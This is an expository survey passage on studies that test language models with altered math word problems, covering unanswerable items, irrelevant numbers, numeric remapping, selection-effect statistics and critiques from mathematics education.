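Leading language models largely avoid the failures on SVAMP that Patel and colleagues found in trained solvers. But SVAMP has been online since 2021 and covers only a few kinds of change. Researchers have since altered problems in new ways, and the reported losses range from nothing to more than 40% of a model's correct answers. The size of the loss depends on the model, the change, and how the experimenters counted.

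### Questions with no answer

Trained solvers had no way to decline a problem, so they wrote an equation even when the question was missing. Language models can decline, and *Benchmarking Hallucination in Large Language Models based on Unanswerable Math Word Problem* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2024) tests whether they do. Two annotators altered problems from SVAMP, ASDiv, GSM8K and MultiArith (a part of MAWPS) so that they no longer had a definite answer. The collection includes an altered problem only if three volunteers all agreed that it was unanswerable. The table gives shortened examples.

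| What is wrong | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vague information | 49% | Jack got some emails in the morning, 5 in the afternoon and 8 in the evening. How many more came in the afternoon and evening than in the morning? |
| Missing information | 32% | Samanta has 8 more points than Mark, who has 50% more than Eric. How many do the three have in total? |
| Unrealistic conditions | 11% | How many triangles with a height and width of 0 inches fit inside a 2-inch square? |
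| Missing question | 5% | Baker made 13 cakes, sold 91 of them and bought 154. How many? |
| Wrong object | 4% | Joshua buys 25 oranges for $12.50 and sells each for 60 cents. How much profit does he make on each apple? |

The full collection has 2,600 of these problems and 2,600 answerable ones, of which 500 come from SVAMP and 100 from ASDiv. A program counted a response as a refusal if it resembled a stock phrase such as "unable to answer" or contained an expression with an unknown, such as 13 − x for Jack's emails.

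Sun and colleagues tested how well 31 models separated answerable from unanswerable problems, using F1 with "unanswerable" as the category to detect. GPT-4 scored highest, at 85.2, while five volunteers averaged 93.2 on a sample of 200 problems. For comparison, a model that called every problem unanswerable would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, giving an F1 of 66.7.

A model gets full credit on an answerable problem for attempting it, even if its number is wrong, so these figures do not compare accuracy before and after a change. Some of the refusals scored as correct are also debatable. Many people would take "apple" in Joshua's problem for a mistake and answer 10 cents.

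### Passages that Wikipedia's editors changed

The most recent evidence on DROP comes from real Wikipedia edits rather than edits written as tests. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, searched Wikipedia's revision history for later versions of the passages in nine reading datasets. They swapped in the later passages and kept the questions and expected answers. In one of the other datasets, most of the edits they examined improved the wording or added detail, and a few were vandalism.

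Thirteen open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters answered the DROP questions, and a response counted as correct if it contained the expected answer. On average, the models lost 22% of their correct answers when the passage changed. This is a relative loss, so a model that had answered 50% of the questions correctly would fall to about 39%. The average losses on the other six datasets in the comparison were between 4% and 13%.

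DROP may look worse partly because the method suits it badly. Wu and colleagues kept a question only if its expected answer still appeared somewhere in the new passage. This check is sensible when the answer is a name copied from the passage, but not when the reader has to calculate it. Suppose a game report mentions three field goals and a 3-yard run, and an editor adds a fourth field goal that the report had left out. The correct count is now 4, but the figure 3 is still in the passage, so the question stays in the test with the wrong answer.

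People checked the edits only for SQuAD, where every answer is a span of text. They looked at 210 cases in which at least one older model had gone from right to wrong after the edit, and could still find the expected answer in 86% of them. About one in seven of these failures was therefore due to the edit, and the proportion could well be higher on DROP.

The losses on DROP also show no clear pattern. The Llama model with 3 billion parameters lost 8%, while a related model with 8 billion lost 22%. The models had to answer without giving any explanation, so the experiment is weak evidence about models that write out their working.

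### Irrelevant numbers

Graph2Tree scored more than 50 points lower on ASDiv-A when an unrelated sentence was added to the problems. *Cutting Through the Noise* (2024) describes a similar test for language models, using problems from existing collections of school mathematics. In one altered problem, a drawer holds 11 rulers and 34 crayons and is 80% full. Tim adds 14 rulers, which makes the drawer 95% full. The solver must find how many rulers there are now, and the answer is still 25.

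An added quantity could not be related to the existing ones, share a unit with any of them, or give new information about them. These rules were meant to keep the answer unchanged. People wrote the altered test problems by hand. The table shows the accuracy of five of the nine models, averaged over one-step and longer problems and over prompts with zero, one or two examples.

| Model | Original problems | With irrelevant numbers |
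|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 93.7% | 78.6% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 90.0% | 69.4% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 86.6% | 70.7% |
| Command R+ | 78.2% | 47.7% |
| Qwen 1.5, 72 billion parameters | 73.4% | 42.9% |

Accuracy fell most on one-step problems. Without examples in the prompt, Gemini's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 65.6% on these problems, but only from 91.7% to 84.4% on multi-step problems. Trained solvers had shown the same weakness on SVAMP.

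The two columns cover different sets of problems. The percentages for one-step problems are consistent with 80 originals and 61 altered ones, which would leave at least 19 originals without an altered version. If those originals were easy, part of the drop comes from their absence rather than from the irrelevant numbers. A score based on 61 problems also has a margin of error of about 12 points.

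The size of the effect depends heavily on where the distractions come from and how they are written. When *Cutting Through the Noise* applied the same rules to GSM8K and had a language model write the distractions, five models lost only 2 to 6 points in 14 of 15 comparisons.

### Numeric remapping

Replacing the numbers in a problem is easy, but the new problem must still make sense and the experimenter must know its answer. Barker, Lakha and colleagues automated the whole process in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026). Their original problems come from GSM8K, MAWPS and MultiArith. In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the solver must find the total.

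1. **Select.** The model GPT-OSS (120 billion parameters) tries the original problem. The program continues only if the answer, here 72, is right.
2. **Find the formula.** GPT-OSS writes the calculation with named quantities: April clips + April clips ÷ divisor. The program puts in the original values, 48 and 2, and checks that the result is 72.
3. **Set limits.** GPT-OSS lists which quantities may change and under what conditions. The number of clips, for example, must remain a positive whole number.
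4. **Choose new numbers.** GPT-OSS proposes 30 for the April clips and 5 for the divisor. The program computes the new answer from the same formula: 30 + 30 ÷ 5 = 36.
5. **Edit the text.** GPT-OSS lists the exact phrases to replace, and the program replaces them. "48" becomes "30", and "half as many" becomes "a fifth as many".
6. **Check.** The program looks for leftover old values, missing new ones and garbled phrases, and discards doubtful problems.

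Editing the text is the delicate step because the same quantity can appear in several places. If a story says that chairs hold two people each and later that "the rest each had two people", changing only the first mention makes the problem contradictory. Of the 1,885 GSM8K problems that GPT-OSS had solved, only 732 passed all the checks, compared with 1,597 of 1,700 for MAWPS and 570 of 593 for MultiArith.

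| Collection | Model | All original problems | Remapped problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GPT-OSS | 94.3% | 87.8% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-R1, 70 billion parameters | 83.0% | 80.6% |
| GSM8K | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 81.4% | 74.2% |
| MAWPS | GPT-OSS | 95.9% | 98.8% |
| MAWPS | DeepSeek-R1 | 88.4% | 96.6% |
| MAWPS | Gemma 4 | 94.5% | 98.2% |
| MultiArith | GPT-OSS | 98.8% | 100% |
| MultiArith | DeepSeek-R1 | 95.7% | 98.2% |
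| MultiArith | Gemma 4 | 97.8% | 98.4% |

On the two collections of short problems, which most resemble ASDiv-A, all three models score higher on the remapped problems than on the originals. This is because the selection had removed the problems that GPT-OSS got wrong, which would include many with a faulty answer key, not because the numbers became easier.

### How selection creates a drop

Barker and colleagues report larger losses on GSM8K than the table suggests: 12.2 points for GPT-OSS, 19.4 for DeepSeek-R1 and 25.8 for Gemma 4. They measure each loss from 100% because GPT-OSS had solved every seed problem, but that baseline is wrong for the other two models. Gemma 4 solved 1,627 of the 2,000 original problems, so it can have solved at most 1,627 of the 1,885 that GPT-OSS solved, or 86.3%. Measured from 100%, it would have shown a loss of at least 13.7 points on the unchanged problems.

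Starting from 100% is also misleading for GPT-OSS. A model that answers a problem correctly once may fail on a second attempt at the very same problem. If p is the model's chance of solving a given problem, then its expected accuracy on a second attempt at the problems it solved the first time is

average of p² / average of p

Suppose a model always solves 90% of the problems and solves each of the other 10% half the time. Its accuracy is 95%. If it tried the problems it solved again, it would score (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.25) / 0.95, or about 97.4%. An experimenter who changed the names in those problems before the second attempt would report a loss of 2.6 points from 100%, although the new names made no difference.

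The spurious drop is largest when errors are equally likely on every problem. The second score then equals the model's ordinary accuracy, so the drop cannot exceed the original error rate. GPT-OSS lost 12.2 points on GSM8K, where this limit is 5.8, so at least 6 points need another explanation if the surviving problems were typical. On MAWPS, it lost 1.2 points and the limit is 4.1, so chance could explain the whole loss.

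The remaining loss on GSM8K may reflect real sensitivity to numbers, but Barker and colleagues relied mainly on automatic checks, which can miss a contradiction in the text. They also note that some models' long responses were counted as wrong because they broke off or had no readable final answer.

An experimenter can avoid the selection effect by testing every problem in both versions and counting changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Kutakh (2026) did this in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* with GSM-Symbolic. Mirzadeh and colleagues made that collection in 2024 by turning 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filling in new names and numbers. On 1,000 pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, solved 97.9% of the originals and 96.6% of the new versions. It solved only the original in 18 pairs and only the new version in 5.

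Kutakh also had the model write Python programs, which a computer then ran. Accuracy fell from 97.2% on the original problems to 95.5% on the perturbed versions. The model failed the perturbed versions of 31 problems it had originally solved, and solved those of 14 it had originally failed. If Kutakh had looked only at the originals that the model solved, the loss would have appeared to be 3.2 points instead of 1.7.

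Older models lost far more accuracy on altered GSM8K problems. Kutakh cites accuracy differences from the original GSM-Symbolic study of up to 15% with new names and numbers, and up to 65% with an added clause that seemed relevant but wasn't. GSM-Plus, another 2024 collection, applies eight kinds of change to GSM8K. According to Kutakh, new numbers lowered accuracy on it by 12% to 14%, and unnecessary information by 32% to 44%. Extra information did more harm than new numbers, as it had for Graph2Tree. Claude Haiku 4.5's small loss may be partly due to memorization, though, because GSM-Symbolic was public before the model's training data ended.

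### Which changes still hurt which models

Small models can still fail after trivial edits. *Fragile Reasoning* (Han, Rizk and Santosh, 2026) replaced the names in 341 GSM8K problems and changed the format of the numbers in another 336, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". It measured the share of pairs in which a model solved the original but not the new version.

| Model | New names | New number format |
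|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% |

Han and colleagues did not count pairs in which the model went from wrong to right, so some of these losses may be due to chance. If a model solves each version of a problem independently with probability p, it will get the original right and the new version wrong with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. The results for new names are mostly below that limit, so they could arise without any overall loss of accuracy. The results for number formats are far above it, so either these models depend on how a number is written or something went wrong in the editing or marking.

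Larger models handle such edits better. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) used language models to write 4,473 altered versions of the 100 problems on which GSM-Symbolic is based, and to check that they were valid. The scores are accuracy weighted toward heavily altered problems, except in the row for original problems.

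| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original problems) | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Paraphrase | 96.5% | 91.7% | 86.7% | 68.5% |
| Misspellings and other noise | 98.9% | 93.5% | 85.3% | 47.2% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6% | 94.7% | 68.3% | 72.9% |
| Long, inessential additions | 99.0% | 93.4% | 64.8% | 77.6% |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1% | 74.0% | 69.2% | 56.1% |

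Adding irrelevant sentences, the change that hurt trained solvers most, had almost no effect on o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash but lowered GPT-4o mini's score by 21 points. Phi-4 mini, the smallest of the four, was most vulnerable to misspellings. All four lost accuracy when the prompt contained instructions that conflicted with the task, such as a command to ignore part of it. This change tests which instructions a model follows more than how well it understands a word problem.

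Golsefid also made problems that have no answer. When information was missing, all four models declined or objected in 92% to 95% of cases. But when a problem rested on an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini scored only 7% to 8%. They usually did the arithmetic and gave a number. Phi-4 mini scored 47%, so this skill does not simply improve with general ability.

Being instructed to give a final number in a fixed format may have encouraged the models to answer. This can't fully explain why they answered problems with impossible premises, because they readily objected to missing information under the same instructions. Unlike a missing number, an impossible premise doesn't prevent the calculation.

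Competition problems show a similar contrast. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from a contest in which entrants predict whether a model that solved a problem will still solve it after the problem is changed. In a sample of olympiad problems, adding a premise that contradicted the rest of the problem was most often decisive, in 43% of cases. Rewording and similar surface changes were decisive in 10% of cases or fewer. These percentages come from only seven problems, attempted by eight systems.

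Ishraq and colleagues then gave two small models human-verified, contradictory versions of problems from American school competitions. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B never pointed out the contradiction in 274 attempts, and in 44% of them it gave the answer to the original problem. Qwen3.5-4B reached its response length limit in 79% of attempts, without declining to answer.

### Four causes of a lower score

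When a model scores lower on altered problems, the cause may be its reading, its arithmetic, its memory or the altered problems themselves, and each possibility requires a different check.

| Cause | Typical sign | Design that can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading | The expression is wrong, for example because it includes an irrelevant number | Ask for the expression alone, or have a computer do the calculation |
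| Arithmetic slip | The expression is right and the result is wrong | Recalculate the model's written working |
| Invalid or ambiguous edit | The model's answer fits a reasonable reading, but the key differs | Have people solve the altered problem without seeing the key |
| Memorized original | The model does well on published problems and worse on equally hard new ones | Write new problems with the same mathematics, and test both sets |

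Kutakh's experiment with Python programs used the first design. Accuracy still fell slightly even though the computer did the arithmetic, so arithmetic errors cannot explain that loss. Either the model set up some of the calculations wrongly or the problems were faulty.

One of Kutakh's examples shows how hard it is to tell a model's misunderstanding from an ambiguity in the problem. Pat's flower bed is 111 feet long, the flowers grow 12 inches wide, and Pat has to leave 1.5 feet between plants. Pat already owns 17 flowers and pays $6 for each new one. The model answered about $162 with all three ways of prompting, but the answer key gives $342. Kutakh suggests that the model misunderstood the problem, but also says the problem may be ambiguous.

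The arithmetic supports the view that the problem is ambiguous. If each plant takes up 1 foot and needs a gap of 1.5 feet, then 111 ÷ 2.5 leaves room for 44 plants, and the 27 that Pat still needs cost $162. The answer key fits a calculation that ignores the width of the flowers, in which 111 ÷ 1.5 gives 74 plants and the 57 new ones cost $342. An unexpected answer is worth checking when a model gives it every time.

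Memorization is the hardest cause to identify from a single result. Skywork could be repeating the original answer because it memorized the competition problem or because it ignored the added premise. Separating these explanations requires original problems that are themselves new. Schlegel and colleagues used invented football reports, and machine reading models still mostly repeated the old answer, so a model can ignore a change without having memorized the original.

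All of these designs still need a second run on the unaltered problems, because without it, ordinary variation in a model's answers between runs can be mistaken for any of the four causes.

### Solving problems without making sense of them

Strohmaier and colleagues, who research mathematics education, object to these tests more broadly, arguing that most word problems in common use can be solved without thinking about the situation at all. In the standard account, pupils should first picture the situation and then turn it into mathematics. Many skip the first step and combine the numbers according to keywords. When first- and second-graders in a well-known French experiment from 1980 were asked the age of a captain whose ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats, 78% calculated an answer, such as 36.

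Strohmaier and colleagues think that language models have perfected this shortcut. They describe a model as turning a string of text into a likely continuation without representing the situation the text describes. A high score on SVAMP or GSM8K is no evidence against this view, because most of the SVAMP problems they sampled, and 95 of the 100 from GSM8K, can be solved without such a representation.

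They therefore gave the five OpenAI models from their SVAMP test two further sets of problems. One set had 48 problems typical of mathematics education, including 20 from PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds. The other had 39 problems from classic experiments on sense-making, such as those about the captain's age and the planks that Steve cannot join.

| Model | Education problems | Classic sense-making problems |
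|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 79.2% | 51.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.6% | 71.8% |
| o3 | 100% | 79.5% |
| GPT-5 | 97.9% | 80.0% |

Fifteen-year-olds solved 41% of the PISA problems on average. To check for memorization, Strohmaier and colleagues wrote 20 new problems with the same mathematics in different settings, and o3 solved all of those too.

The weak results came from problems that make no sense. The five models declined to give a solution in only about a third of their answers to these problems, mostly when the question had an obvious mismatch, as with the captain. In subtler cases, they often calculated an answer anyway, and o3 did so for 29% of the nonsensical problems. Other problems had a realistic solution that required knowledge of the situation, as with Steve's planks. For these, the share of answers that took the situation into account rose from 47%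 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 85% for o3.

The best reply is that these results don't establish what the models are unable to do. The children who calculated the captain's age knew that it didn't depend on the number of goats. Strohmaier and colleagues explain that pupils learn that a school problem always has a numerical answer, and they give the answer the teacher seems to want. The instructions similarly encouraged the models to calculate by telling them that they were solving a mathematical word problem. Strohmaier and colleagues expect that training or prompting models to check for realism would improve the results.

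They also marked some responses as failures even though the model had noticed what was wrong. GPT-4.1, for example, remarked that a result of −3 peaches was unusual but continued with the calculation, which counted as unacceptable for a nonsensical problem.

Writing text one word at a time also doesn't rule out an internal picture of the problem, because it describes only how the answer comes out. The Llama model that Cheng and colleagues examined represented the operation separately from the story, which is more than matching phrases to answers. But this finding concerns the mathematics of a problem and doesn't show that the model would notice an impossible situation.

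Leading models now also do research-level mathematics, including proofs of results that had long been open. Keyword matching can hardly explain this, and models that can do it are unlikely to fail at school arithmetic because the reasoning is too hard for them. Most of the perturbation studies tested much weaker models, so the average losses they report provide little evidence about the leading ones. But a model can be very good at proofs and still not question a false premise unprompted. Mathematicians usually state open problems carefully, and a wrong step in a proof can be found by checking, whereas a word problem in which Baker sells 91 of 13 cakes requires the solver to doubt the question.
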